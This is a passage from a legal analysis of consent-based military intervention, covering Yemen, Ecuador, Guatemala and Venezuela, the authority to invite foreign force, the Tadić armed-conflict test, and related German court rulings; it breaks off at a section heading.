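Hadi based his request on the right of self-defense in Article 51 as well as on Arab League treaties. This was odd, because a government fighting its own citizens at home does not need Article 51. He may have been trying to present a civil war as an attack from abroad, since he wrote that "regional Powers" were supporting the Houthis, by which he presumably meant Iran. But foreign arms and money do not automatically amount to an armed attack, and Hadi's letter gave no evidence of anything more. The Gulf states added other grievances, including Houthi missiles, military exercises near the Saudi border and an attack on Saudi territory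 in November 2009. They described what the Houthis might do next but reported no new attack across the border. Their case for self-defense in March 2015 was weak, so the campaign depended mainly on Hadi's consent. In a United Nations (2015) letter that April, the Gulf states again presented the campaign as a response to his request.

Hadi set fewer limits in his letter than Iraq had in its letter of the previous September. He named the enemies, but he did not confine his neighbors to air strikes, ask them to spare populated areas or mention an end date. His government was about to lose its last city and was in a poor position to bargain over terms.

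### What the Security Council gave him

Besides seeking help from Yemen's neighbors, Hadi asked the Security Council to authorize action by "willing countries", according to Al Arabiya's *Yemen asks U.N. to back military action by willing countries* (2015). Al Arabiya's *UNSC members stand behind GCC resolution on Yemen* (2015) reported that the Gulf states then sought a resolution they could enforce militarily under Chapter VII.

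The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2216 (2015)*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter on April 14 with Russia abstaining, did not authorize an air campaign. It demanded that the Houthis stop fighting, leave Sanaa and the other areas they had seized, and give up captured weapons. It also imposed an arms embargo on named individuals and those acting for them. These individuals included the Houthi leader and Saleh, the former president, who had allied himself with the Houthis, his old enemies. The only things the resolution authorized states to take by force were embargoed arms, which they could also dispose of.

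Resolution 2216 still helped the coalition a good deal. The Council noted Hadi's request for military intervention without criticizing it, and reaffirmed its support for "the legitimacy of the President of Yemen". It had already supported his legitimacy in a statement on March 22, two days before his request, so the resolution did not have to endorse him retroactively.

The binding part of the resolution makes little sense without the sentence about Hadi's legitimacy, even though that sentence is in the preamble, which is not binding. The Council ordered the Houthis to cease all actions "exclusively within the authority of the legitimate Government of Yemen", and in 2015 that can only have meant Hadi's government. The better reading is that the Council settled who could speak for Yemen and left the lawfulness of the bombing to the ordinary rules on consent.

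### Who could speak for Yemen?

If authority depends on effective control, Hadi's invitation was probably void. In late March 2015 he had a weak hold on Aden and could not enforce orders in most of the large cities. Byrne argues that a government no longer speaks for the state once it is only one of several parties to a civil war.

Under a strict test of effective control, nobody could have invited foreign troops into Yemen in 2015. The Houthis held Sanaa, the ministries and many army units, but they were still fighting for the south and east. A movement that takes power by force normally has to settle its control before other states accept it as the government. If the Houthis had gone on to take the whole country, they could have invited Iran, and further Saudi bombing would have been an attack on Yemen. A serious drawback of the test is that a government loses the right to ask for help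 just when a coup is succeeding.

International recognition gives the opposite result. Nearly every state continued to deal with Hadi as president, while the Houthis had almost no recognition, although Iran accepted an ambassador from them in 2019. The objection to this test is that recognition is political, and an intervening state can recognize whichever claimant will invite it. That danger is greatest when the claimant owes his position to the intervening state, as critics say of Venezuela's leadership in 2026. It was smaller in Yemen because Hadi had held office for three years before the intervention, and governments with no part in the campaign also accepted him as president.

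Hadi had the stronger claim to govern on constitutional or democratic grounds, though not by much. He had won an election without an opponent, his term was arguably over and he had once resigned. The Houthis had no such claim, having tried to replace the government by force and then dissolved parliament through their own "constitutional declaration". But states do not consistently apply a test of constitutional or democratic legitimacy. Unelected rulers have invited foreign troops for decades, and few governments have objected on that ground.

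President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine fled Kyiv in February 2014, and Russia soon produced a letter in which he asked for its troops. His claim to the presidency was at least arguable, because parliament had removed him without following the impeachment procedure, but most states rejected his invitation. Like President Hadi of Yemen, he had lost control of his capital and appealed to a powerful neighbor. Critics accused Western governments of a double standard, and the charge has some merit. The main legal difference is that a parliament sitting in Kyiv had installed a new government, which other states recognized, whereas hardly any state recognized the Houthis. Neither constitutional title nor control alone explains the different responses, since Yanukovych's title was arguable and both presidents had lost control.

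The strongest ground for Hadi's authority to consent is endorsement by the Security Council, which Graham's manual treats as conclusive when it comes in a binding resolution. Gambia in 2017 also fits this approach. Adama Barrow had won an election but never governed, and he took his oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The Council endorsed his recognition as president, and West African troops entered at his request. In many disputes the test gives no answer, because any permanent member can veto an endorsement.

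The best account of these cases is that an existing government that loses its capital keeps its authority as long as other states, and especially the Security Council, keep accepting it. Control still matters, because a rival that holds the country firmly for long enough will gain acceptance. On this view, Hadi could validly consent in March 2015 and the Houthis could not. Whether any government may invite help in a civil war is a separate question. The objection to such invitations is stronger in Yemen than it was in Iraq, since the Houthis were a Yemeni movement with a political program and the Council had not listed them as terrorists.

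### Consent from Riyadh

Living in exile makes it hard for a government to withdraw its consent. Hadi had the legal right to tell the coalition to stop at any time, but he depended on Saudi Arabia for his safety, his income and any hope of returning. Even after his government recovered Aden in the summer of 2015, he spent most of his time in Riyadh. Outsiders had little way of telling whether he still wanted the campaign or just could not risk opposing it.

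In April 2022, in Riyadh, Hadi transferred his powers to an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council under al-Alimi, who had joked about lying to parliament. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi officials had pushed Hadi to step down and then confined him to his home. The constitution did not provide for such a council, so its claim to speak for Yemen relies heavily on foreign recognition, supported by its forces' control of much of the south and east. If the Saudis did force Hadi out, that taints the council's origin, but other states' acceptance of it over several years counts for more.

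The council has shown that it can withdraw consent from at least one partner. In December 2025 southern separatists, whom the United Arab Emirates had long supported, seized large areas in the east. On December 30 al-Alimi canceled a defense agreement with the Emirates and ordered Emirati forces to leave within 24 hours. Several members objected that he could not decide this alone, but the Emirates announced that they would withdraw their remaining troops. Al-Alimi had Saudi Arabia's support, and the council would find it much harder to order the Saudis themselves to leave.

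### American strikes, acknowledged and denied

The United States has fought two separate enemies in Yemen. One is the Houthis, who had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. When the United States and Britain began bombing them in January 2024, Washington reported its strikes to the Security Council as self-defense. The United States bombed the Houthis again from mid-March to early May 2025, in a campaign President Trump announced as a defense of American ships and aircraft and of freedom of navigation. Washington did not base either campaign on a Yemeni request.

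The Leadership Council blamed the Houthis for bringing the 2025 bombing on Yemen and did not treat it as an attack on the state. This response would have supported a claim of consent, but less strongly than an invitation to bomb would have. Without consent, the United States probably had to rely on the disputed claim that Yemen's government was unable to stop the Houthis itself.

The United States used to rely openly on host-state consent for strikes against al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. Arab News reported that, after a wave of strikes in early 2017, the Pentagon confirmed more than 30, conducted in partnership with the Yemeni government. That government had lost the capital more than two years earlier.

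The United States has not confirmed any strikes on AQAP since 2020, so more recent ones have no acknowledged legal basis. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) describes reports of renewed American attacks on the group despite official denials. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counted 21 reported American drone strikes between January 2025 and March 2026, according to *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention*. Kurdistan24's *US Airstrike in Yemen Kills Five Suspected Al-Qaeda Militants* describes one reported strike a few weeks after the ceasefire with the Houthis.

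The reports continued into the autumn of 2026. *Suspected U.S. drone strike kills alleged al-Qaeda member in SE Yemen* (2026), a Xinhua report, cites a local security official who said that a drone hit a vehicle in the southeastern province of Hadramout on September 22, killing one suspected AQAP member and wounding another. DeCamp (2026) notes in *Suspected US Drone Strike Kills Alleged al-Qaeda Member in Southeast Yemen* that Washington did not confirm the strike. These accounts come largely from anonymous local officials, and other states have flown armed drones over Yemen, so some of the attributions could be wrong. But the number of similar reports makes it likely that the American campaign has continued.

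If the United States carried out the reported strikes, the Leadership Council could validly permit them. Many were in Marib and Hadramout, where the council's side has far more control than in Sanaa, so its authority to consent is easier to defend there than in Houthi territory. It is not known whether the council has given permission. Israel National News reported that neither the American military nor Yemen's recognized government commented immediately after missiles destroyed a house in Marib. Hadi's 2012 statement is poor evidence of consent to these strikes, because he claimed to approve strikes at the time individually and he left office in 2022. The United States would need permission from the present government, which it can hardly make public while it denies the strikes.

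### The war of November 2026

Saudi Arabia, by contrast, announces its strikes. Al-Monitor's *Yemen's Houthis launch strikes after Saudi coalition's 'special operation'* (2026) reports that fighting with the Houthis resumed in the summer of 2026 after a long lull. The Saudi-led coalition said on November 18 that it had destroyed 60 military targets in four provinces, including tunnels that held ballistic missiles, according to Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition says it carried out military operation against Houthis* (2026). Two days later the coalition bombed the port of Hodeidah, the main entry point for food in the Houthi-held north.

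The coalition still calls itself the "Coalition to Restore Legitimacy in Yemen", a name that refers to the invitation of 2015, as in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Coalition Destroys 60 Houthi Military Targets in 4 Yemeni Regions* (2026). But its stated reasons have shifted toward self-defense. International Business Times' *Saudi-led forces strike Yemen's Houthis as Pakistan deploys troops* (2026) reports that at the end of November the coalition's spokesman called new strikes a military response to Houthi attacks on civilians. The self-defense argument is much stronger than it was in 2015. Ghania and Al Gebaly's *Saudi-led forces strike Yemen port as Houthis warn airlines off the kingdom* (2026) reports that the Houthis struck the tallest skyscraper in Riyadh the day before the Hodeidah raid.

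The two justifications support each other. Self-defense is Saudi Arabia's reason for fighting, and consent answers the objection that it is using force on the territory of a state that did not attack it. The recognized government plainly supports the campaign. Its information minister assured the public after the Hodeidah strike that the port was still working, and Arab News' *Yemen army claims 875 strikes on Houthi targets, says 130 fighters neutralized* (2026) shows its army fighting the same enemy. This is good evidence of current consent, though a written request stating the purposes and limits of the new campaign would be better than a letter sent to the Gulf monarchs more than eleven years ago.

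Resolution 2216 did not authorize states to bomb a Yemeni port to enforce the arms embargo. The Council called on them to inspect cargo in their own territory and authorized them to seize banned items they discovered. The coalition said the equipment it attacked at Hodeidah was used for smuggling and for moving weapons. Whatever the government in Aden has agreed to, the coalition must still show that what it hit was a military target and that the expected harm to civilians, including any loss of food supplies, was not excessive.

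### The Ramstein case

Yemen's consent left the relatives of people killed by American drones with few places to complain. On August 29, 2012, a month before Hadi's interview, a strike on the village of Khashamir in Hadramout killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Hadi said he approved every strike, so the Yemeni state was unlikely to take up the relatives' case. An American court refused to examine whether the attack was legal because it considered that a political question, according to the German judgment in the ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*.

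Members of the family had meanwhile sued Germany in 2014 to make the government stop the use of Ramstein, an American air base in southwestern Germany, for strikes in Yemen. American forces control armed drones abroad through a satellite relay station at the base. They had told the German defense ministry about the planned station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany had raised no objection.

The plaintiffs did not dispute Yemen's consent, which the 2015 judgment of the Cologne administrative court, translated by Pirnay, includes in its summary of their case. The consent even worked against them. According to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), the Cologne court thought it reasonable to assume that the United States was supporting Yemen's government in an armed conflict with AQAP, because it carried out its strikes in agreement with that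 government. Consent can thus help show that the intervening state has joined the host's existing war, so that the law of war applies to its attacks.

The Cologne court dismissed the claim. In 2019 an appeal court in Münster partly reversed that decision and ordered the German government to make sure any American use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the order in 2020. It held that Germany's diplomatic efforts were enough, as ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* recounts from the claimants' side. Two of the relatives then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against them on July 15, 2025.

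The judges nevertheless recognized a duty toward people abroad. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain it in two steps. Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even in matters connected with other countries. Nobody can sue on that mandate alone. It becomes a concrete duty to protect life, which individuals can enforce, if two conditions are met:

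1. There is a sufficient connection to German state authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
2. There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life.

The duty extends to foreigners living outside Germany. Frau and Brunner argue that the relay station satisfied the first condition because the Americans had built infrastructure on German soil that was central to their drone operations.

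The claim failed on the second. Isolated violations are not enough, and civilian deaths do not by themselves prove systematic ones. The judges also gave considerable weight to the German government's legal view, provided it was defensible. They found the American interpretation of the law of war defensible, including on who counts as a target and how much harm to bystanders is allowed, and found that American practice stayed within it.

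This standard is hard to meet. Claimants have to prove a pattern in a secret program run by another state, and they lose if that state's reading of the law is at least arguable. Under the standard, however, the host's consent does not excuse a third state that lends its territory to the operation. Yemen could waive only its own objection to American force, not Germany's duties under the German constitution.

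The Constitutional Court applied the same approach in February 2026, when it declined to hear a complaint from a man in Gaza about German arms exports to Israel. It held that Germany's export licensing law already fulfilled the general mandate. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without limits* criticizes this result for leaving the government almost unchecked. No claimant has yet met both conditions in either dispute.

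## Ecuador and Guatemala 2026: consent to strikes on criminal gangs

In March 2026, President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador publicly announced that American forces would join his campaign against drug gangs. His authority to invite them is hard to dispute, since he governs from his own capital, unlike Hadi of Yemen. But Hadi was fighting an armed movement that had captured Sanaa, whereas most of Noboa's enemies are criminals, whom a government normally has to arrest. His invitation therefore raises the question of whether a host can permit force that it could not lawfully use itself.

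### The bombing at San Martín

Ecuador was one of Latin America's safest countries until gangs began fighting over its drug routes. It recorded 1,189 homicides in 2019 and more than 9,200 in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Dangerous Partnership*. In January 2024, after gunmen took over a television station and a gang leader escaped from prison, President Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" and labeled 22 gangs terrorist groups. The United States added two of the largest, Los Choneros and Los Lobos, to its terrorist list in September 2025.

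Noboa announced the joint operations on March 2, 2026. The best-documented one took place around San Martín, a settlement of 27 families on the Colombian border. Human Rights Watch found that on March 1 Ecuadorian soldiers burned two wooden houses there that had apparently stood empty for years. On March 3, soldiers landed by helicopter at a farm, seized four Colombian workers, beat them and set fire to several buildings. They gave the men electric shocks at a military base and released them before dawn without charge. An aircraft bombed one of the empty houses the same day, and on March 6 three bombs fell on the farm.

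Ecuador's government described the farm as a training site for about 50 traffickers from the Border Commands, a Colombian armed group whose leaders include former guerrillas and paramilitaries. The Pentagon called it a "narco-terrorist supply complex" (Welch 2026). On March 24, The New York Times reported that it was a dairy farm (Office of Senator Welch 2026). According to Isacson's *Before More People Are Hurt*, Ecuador's defense ministry denied this and said that intelligence "validated in cooperation with the United States" had led to the workers' detention.

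There is much better evidence that the site was a farm than that it was a camp. Human Rights Watch saw containers of rennet, which is used to make cheese, in the burned buildings, and receipts for cheese the owner had sold in January and February. A satellite image from the previous October shows cattle. The army replied that the Border Commands often use farms as cover, which is plausible, but it gave no specific evidence that this farm was a camp. It also claimed that its soldiers had found a rifle and ammunition, but a police report contradicts this.

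It is not clear whose aircraft dropped the bombs on March 6. Human Rights Watch attributes the attack to Ecuador's army, but Noboa said that both countries' equipment had taken part, and the Pentagon's spokesman wrote that his department had "executed targeted action" at Ecuador's request. President Trump told Congress that American ground forces had not come into contact with hostile forces. *Did the United States Just Bomb Ecuador?*, published in Just Security, reads that oddly specific wording as a sign that American aircraft had attacked. The United States is responsible for the bombing itself if its aircraft took part, and for its assistance if it only helped plan the attack.

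The American legal basis was Ecuador's permission. Trump wrote in a March 9 letter, printed in the White House's *House Document 119-141* (2026), that the action took place "at the invitation of, with the consent of, and in partnership with" Ecuador's government. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260309A* (2026) lists no Article 51 report to the UN, so the United States does not seem to have formally claimed self-defense. A State Department spokeswoman also said in September that the operations took place at Ecuador's request and under its sovereignty, according to Teleamazonas' *Portavoz de EE.UU.: operaciones en Ecuador se hacen a pedido del Gobierno* (2026).

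Ecuador's constitutional ban on foreign military bases, which 61 percent of voters refused to lift in November 2025, is a weak objection to this consent. The ban does not obviously prohibit visiting troops, and an existing agreement lets American forces move freely around the country for joint work against drug trafficking. Noboa says the Americans at Taura air base are there only for "temporary activities", according to Dominican Republic Post's *Ecuador and US review joint military operations, official says* (2026).

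Noboa could consent to strikes only in Ecuador. On March 13 a family on the Colombian side of the border found an unexploded 500-pound bomb on their property. Colombia's defense ministry concluded that it had hit the ground in Ecuador and bounced about 210 meters into Colombia. A bounce across the border is not an invasion, but if an aircraft had dropped the bomb directly on Colombia, Ecuador's consent would not have been a valid defense against Colombia's complaint.

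### Guatemala's request and denial

Guatemala's president, Bernardo Arévalo, denied giving the kind of permission that Noboa had announced. On May 28, 2026, The New York Times cited three people familiar with the talks who said Arévalo had agreed in a call with Hegseth to "both airstrikes and other military action" (quoted in Common Dreams). The newspaper also cited a letter from Guatemala's government to Hegseth, according to Democracy Now!'s *Guatemala Denies Reports It Agreed to Allow U.S. Strikes Against Narcotraffickers* (2026).

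Arévalo replied the same day that "there is no agreement," only a request, within existing agreements, for types of collaboration that had taken place before, according to the Associated Press (2026). A week later General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, visited him to discuss expanding the two countries' defense partnership, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Gen. Donovan Visits Guatemala* (2026).

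Arévalo has given two slightly different legal reasons for refusing joint operations. He told the news agency AFP that Guatemala's constitution does not allow joint military operations with foreign forces, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Military Ops in Guatemala* (2026). In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his view that they would be illegal without the approval of Guatemala's congress. Under the first rule no official can authorize a joint strike, while under the second the congress can but the president alone cannot. The second rule concerns who may bind the state, so it falls under Article 46 of the treaty convention. Since the president himself announced the rule, Washington could hardly claim that a breach was not obvious.

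Even if Arévalo did agree on the telephone, his denial ended whatever he had agreed to, much as Kabila's accusation ended Congo's consent, unless he had given Hegseth the kind of assurance that Pakistan's Gilani gave the American ambassador. Gilani objected in public to strikes he had accepted in private, but he had told the ambassador that his government would protest in parliament and then ignore them. Arévalo's admitted request does not establish consent either, because a request for familiar forms of collaboration does not cover air strikes. The United States should treat Guatemala as not having consented to strikes until its government clearly says otherwise.

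### When crime becomes armed conflict

Even undisputed consent does not settle whether the law of war or law-enforcement rules apply. That depends on whether there is an armed conflict, which courts decide using a test from *Prosecutor v. Tadić*, the first case before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1995 the tribunal held that a non-international armed conflict exists when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organized armed groups, or between such groups. *Consent is Not Enough* (Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues, 2016) shows that other international courts and several countries' military manuals have adopted the test.

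The test has two requirements, and the first is that the group be organized. It needs at least a command structure that could make its members obey the law of war. The tribunal's later judgments also considered whether the group was disciplined, had supplies, and could speak with one voice.

The second part is intensity. Judges look at how serious the clashes are and whether they are spreading, which weapons the two sides use, how many people die and how many civilians flee. They also consider whether the government has sent in troops, whether anyone is besieging or shelling towns, whether there are front lines, and whether the Security Council has taken up the situation. None of these indicators is decisive alone. According to the tribunal, the requirement is meant to separate armed conflict from banditry, short-lived insurrections and terrorist activity.

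Deadly violence alone does not establish an armed conflict. Yemeni government forces killed demonstrators during the 2011 protests, but the US State Department and Human Rights Watch both dated the start of the armed conflict to May of that year. According to a study that Hathaway and colleagues quote, the earlier attacks were mostly sporadic, and armed groups that sided with the protesters had mainly defended them and had not gone after government forces.

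Whether violence amounts to an armed conflict depends on the facts, not on what the government calls it. In the past, governments often refused to admit that they were in an armed conflict for fear of dignifying the rebels, as France did in Algeria and Britain in Northern Ireland. Noboa has the opposite incentive. His opponents are gangs that he has already called terrorists, and calling the violence an armed conflict appears to let his soldiers kill people whom the police would have to arrest.

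### Do Ecuador's gangs qualify?

There is a reasonable case that some of Ecuador's gangs meet the *Tadić* test for armed conflict. The country had the second-highest homicide rate in the Western Hemisphere in 2025. Its gangs have used car bombs, and the struggle between them led to prison massacres that killed about 500 detainees between 2021 and 2024. About 71 percent of the population lived within five kilometers of a battle, an explosion or an attack on civilians in 2025. The gangs want money rather than political power, but motive is not part of the test.

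But these figures measure violence across the country, while the test concerns fighting between the government and a particular group. A homicide total includes shopkeepers murdered by extortionists and gang members killed by rivals. A war between Los Choneros and Los Lobos might qualify as an armed conflict without making the government a party to it. The government also cannot count its clashes with 22 gangs, some of them rivals, as one conflict.

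Ecuador's Constitutional Court has ruled several times that the government did not supply enough information to justify its claim of armed conflict. In September 2025 the court struck down a law that gave the president sweeping powers to declare an armed conflict and to authorize lethal force that Ecuadorian and human rights law would otherwise prohibit. In June 2026 Noboa issued another decree asserting an armed conflict. The decree promised pardons, reduced sentences or amnesties to soldiers and police for crimes committed during the conflict, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that the conflict makes their actions lawful.

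The court has not ruled on the Border Commands, the supposed target at San Martín. They are more likely than a street gang to qualify as a party to an armed conflict, because they have operated for years on both sides of the border and their leaders include former guerrillas. But nothing known about the March operation helps show an armed conflict with them. The soldiers at the farm found workers resting after a morning of planting grass, and Trump reported no fighting on the ground.

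To show that an armed conflict exists with any one group, the governments would have to establish who commands it and whether its members obey. They would also need a record of its battles with soldiers or police, including dates, weapons and casualties on both sides. The United States would then have to show that it had joined Ecuador's conflict with that group. It has claimed to be in an armed conflict of its own with some of these organizations, but it has not published evidence of this kind. Without such evidence, other states have good reason to assume that peacetime rules apply.

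### Who may be killed, and after what warning

If a gang is a party to an armed conflict and its leader is one of its fighters, soldiers may attack him even while he is asleep at home. On the usual view, they don't have to warn him or try to arrest him first. They must take feasible precautions to spare his family and neighbors, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive. When circumstances permit, soldiers must also warn civilians whom an attack may affect. The gang's accountant remains a civilian, and soldiers may not target him unless he takes a direct part in the fighting.

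Outside an armed conflict, the sleeping man is a suspect. Police may kill him only if he poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury and nothing less would stop him. The UN's 1990 *Basic Principles* on police use of firearms also require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to respond, unless that would endanger someone or would clearly be pointless. A bomb gives him no chance to surrender. These rules apply however many murders he has committed.

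Some acts are unlawful under both sets of rules. The soldiers who tortured the four farm workers broke the law whether or not Ecuador was in an armed conflict. If the site was only a dairy farm, bombing it was unlawful even in war, because attackers may hit only military targets and must do what they feasibly can to check that a target is military. An honest and reasonable mistake can be a defense, but Ecuadorian soldiers had been in the farmyard three days before the bombing and had an unusually good chance to find out what the site was.

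On September 23, 2026, Ecuadorian forces killed Carlos Germán Muñoz Jara, an alleged gang leader known as Charlie, and two guards. *U.S. Troops Are Now Fighting the Drug War on the Ground* (Dubé, 2026) quotes the defense minister as saying afterwards, "We said it was either prison or hell." The next day, 50 American military personnel joined more than 300 police officers in raids in Guayaquil and elsewhere that led to more than 30 arrests. CBS News' *U.S. troops help Ecuador arrest dozens linked to notorious Mexican cartel* (2026) quotes the interior minister confirming that American troops took part.

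Under law-enforcement rules, the killing of Muñoz Jara was lawful only if he or his guards threatened lives when the soldiers fired. Killing prisoners is unlawful even in war. According to Ecuadorinmediato's *EE. UU. suspende operaciones militares conjuntas con Ecuador mientras investiga operativo* (2026), American officials are investigating whether the men died in Ecuadorian custody and whether American forces had any role. Ecuador's defense minister said the operation was conducted in cooperation with US Southern Command. A Pentagon official said American troops did not take part, but investigators had not yet established whether they had supplied intelligence or other support.

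Radio Santa Fe's *EE.UU. frenó operaciones militares conjuntas con Ecuador* (2026) reported that the United States paused joint operations in mid-October because of the investigation. Hegseth met Noboa in Quito in November to discuss the matter, and the interior minister said afterwards that the two countries had an action plan. An intervening state can evidently look into its host's conduct when it wants to, but an inquiry before the September operation would have done more good. Human Rights Watch had already published its findings on San Martín in July.

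### Canada and the Oregon occupiers

Hathaway and colleagues want that examination to come first. Their article begins with a standoff in Oregon, where armed activists occupied the empty headquarters of a wildlife refuge on January 2, 2016. Their leaders claimed as many as 100 supporters and said they were prepared to stay for years and to fight and die. President Obama could have sent the police, but he could not have ordered a drone strike, because the occupation did not amount to a war.

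The article then describes a hypothetical in which Obama invites Canada to bomb the occupiers. Three familiar rules seem to make this lawful: American consent means Canada does not breach Article 2(4), Canada may normally presume that the consent is valid under American law, and Canada's human rights duties are weaker abroad than at home. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they would let one government invite another to use force that neither could lawfully use against its own people.

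According to the paper, a host can permit only what it could lawfully do itself. If the United States may not bomb the occupiers, it breaks international law by asking Canada to do so, and Canada may not rely on consent that manifestly violates human rights. Each government must therefore decide for itself, before any attack, whether an armed conflict exists. If one does, Canada may fight under the law of war as the United States could. If not, Canada must respect both its own human rights obligations and those of the United States.

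Just Security's *The Law of Consent-Based Interventions* concedes that this requires somewhat less of the intervening state than Deeks's duty to inquire. The intervening state loses the benefit of the consent only if the violation is obvious. Canada would certainly lose it in the Oregon case. In Ecuador, a court has repeatedly questioned the government's claim of armed conflict, so the United States is at least on notice.

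In Just Security's *A Dangerous Legal Loophole*, Crootof applies the argument to American operations in 2026. She concludes that strikes in Latin America based only on the host's consent are probably unlawful, because the targets seem to be criminals and not combatants. She includes the June killing of the Tren de Aragua gang's leader in Venezuela, where the government's consent raises separate problems. She acknowledges that the facts are incomplete and that some of these conflicts, perhaps including Ecuador's, may meet the *Tadić* test, but she objects that nobody in the Trump administration appears to be asking whether they do. She adds that an armed conflict in Ecuador would not justify strikes elsewhere in Latin America.

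### Is the consent invalid, or only the killing unlawful?

Anders Henriksen, an international lawyer quoted by Hathaway and colleagues, thinks that valid consent always prevents a violation of Article 2(4), even if the host could not lawfully have used the same force itself. In his view, the intervening state may still have killed someone unlawfully, but it has not used force against the host.

Henriksen has the better reading of the present law, because it is hard to see a state that asked for a strike as its victim. The legal grounds for the opposite view are also weak. They include Article 46, which concerns only who may bind a state and how, and two of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state break international law, but it does not invalidate consent. Article 41 applies only to serious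 breaches of peremptory norms.

The disagreement matters less to the people targeted than to the two governments, because on either view a host's consent cannot justify killing a suspect who threatens nobody. If Hathaway and colleagues are right, a later government of Ecuador could also accuse the United States of using unlawful force against Ecuador, even though a former Ecuadorian president had requested the strikes. On Henriksen's view it could not make that claim, and the remedy would have to come from human rights law.

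Human rights law is least certain in how it applies to an intervening state acting abroad. Ecuador's duties clearly apply throughout its own territory, and consenting to foreign strikes there does not remove them. Hathaway and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the United States does not consider itself bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights outside its own territory. International courts and monitoring bodies mostly disagree, but they usually require the state to have effective control over the place or the person, and a state striking from the air may not control either.

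The European Court of Human Rights and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights have treated attacks from the air differently. In 2001 the Court rejected a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, holding that the bombing did not bring the victims within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In 1999 the Commission held Cuba responsible for shooting down two civilian aircraft over international waters. The Commission's approach is more convincing, because under the Court's approach a state that captures a man abroad must respect his rights but can avoid that duty by killing him from a distance.

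The narrow view could produce an odd result in a case from March 2026, when drones attacked two Ecuadorian fishing boats near the Galápagos Islands. Survivors told Human Rights Watch that armed Americans then hooded and handcuffed them aboard another vessel. The US military denies any involvement. If the survivors are right, the Americans plainly had control over them once they were handcuffed, but on the narrow view the same Americans might have owed them nothing when the explosives hit the boats a few hours earlier.

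Crootof tries to avoid this uncertainty by arguing that an intervening state acting on consent must comply with the host's human rights obligations as well as its own. This overstates existing law, because a treaty that Ecuador has signed does not bind the United States just because American troops are there. But Ecuador can require foreign forces to follow its treaties by writing them into its consent, much as Iraq referred to its constitution when it requested strikes in September 2014. If American forces then shot an unarmed suspect, they would exceed Ecuador's consent, and Ecuador would have a claim against the United States under Article 2(4) even on Henriksen's view.

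## Venezuela 2026: consent after a forced change of leader

In June 2026, the government of Venezuela's interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, took part in an American operation that killed Héctor Rusthenford Guerrero Flores, known as Niño Guerrero, the head of the gang Tren de Aragua. Five months earlier, American forces had seized her predecessor, and President Trump had threatened her government with more force. Unlike Noboa in Ecuador, Rodríguez had reason to fear for her own freedom if she refused American help. Both governments say they worked together, so the main legal question is whether Venezuela was free to refuse.

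### The seizure of Maduro

Early on January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face criminal charges. The attack took less than half an hour, according to Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, and Venezuelan officials said it killed at least 80 people. Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela until it could arrange a transition.

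American officials called the operation law enforcement, saying that the troops were executing an arrest warrant and that the bombing protected them. But a state needs the host's consent even to arrest someone on the host's territory, and the United States did not claim to have it. The Security Council had not authorized force, and drug trafficking is not an armed attack. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) described the operation as aggression "without the semblance of a legal justification". Maduro's reelection in 2024 was dubious, but a flawed election does not give another state permission to invade.

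Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, took over within days. At first she insisted that he was still "the only President of Venezuela" and demanded his release. On January 4 Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said, in Just Security's summary of their statements, that her government had to run the country as they wished or face American military force and "a personal fate like Maduro's".

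The United States and Venezuela then restored diplomatic ties in March, after a seven-year break, according to Dawn's *US-Venezuela joint operation kills leader of Tren de Aragua gang* (2026). Pulzo's *Gobierno de Trump respaldó inmunidad para Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) reported that by July the United States had recognized Rodríguez as interim president and was supporting her claim to legal immunity.

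### Two accounts of the June operation

On June 12 Trump announced that a "swift and lethal kinetic" American strike had killed Guerrero. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it had hit a Tren de Aragua compound in Venezuela earlier that week, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says U.S. military strike killed leader of Tren de Aragua gang* (2026). Trump published a short aerial video of a small building exploding. He said his government had coordinated the attack closely with "our friends in Venezuela".

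Venezuela's government gave its own account some hours later in a communiqué, printed in Diario Primicia's *Gobierno nacional emite comunicado sobre la muerte de "Niño Guerrero"* (2026). It described a "combined operation" by the two countries' security agencies in the southeast of Bolívar state. It said that clashes broke out with gang members and that Guerrero was "neutralized" during them. The government acknowledged specialized technological support and shared intelligence but did not mention an air strike.

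Both accounts may be true. Venezuelan forces could have fought the gang near the compound before or after the strike, and "technological support" could be a euphemism for an American aircraft. But a government that agrees to a joint ground operation with American intelligence has not necessarily agreed to an American strike. The best evidence that Venezuela did agree is that it issued its communiqué after Trump had described the strike and did not object to anything he had said. The next day General Donovan of US Southern Command thanked Venezuelan security forces for their support in a "successful joint operation", according to Just Security's *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*. Neither government has said when they reached their agreement, which matters because consent given after the strike would have been too late.

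Venezuela also had a legal reason to prefer its own version, because law-enforcement rules can permit killing a suspect in a gunfight but almost never in a planned strike on a building.

### When a threat makes consent void

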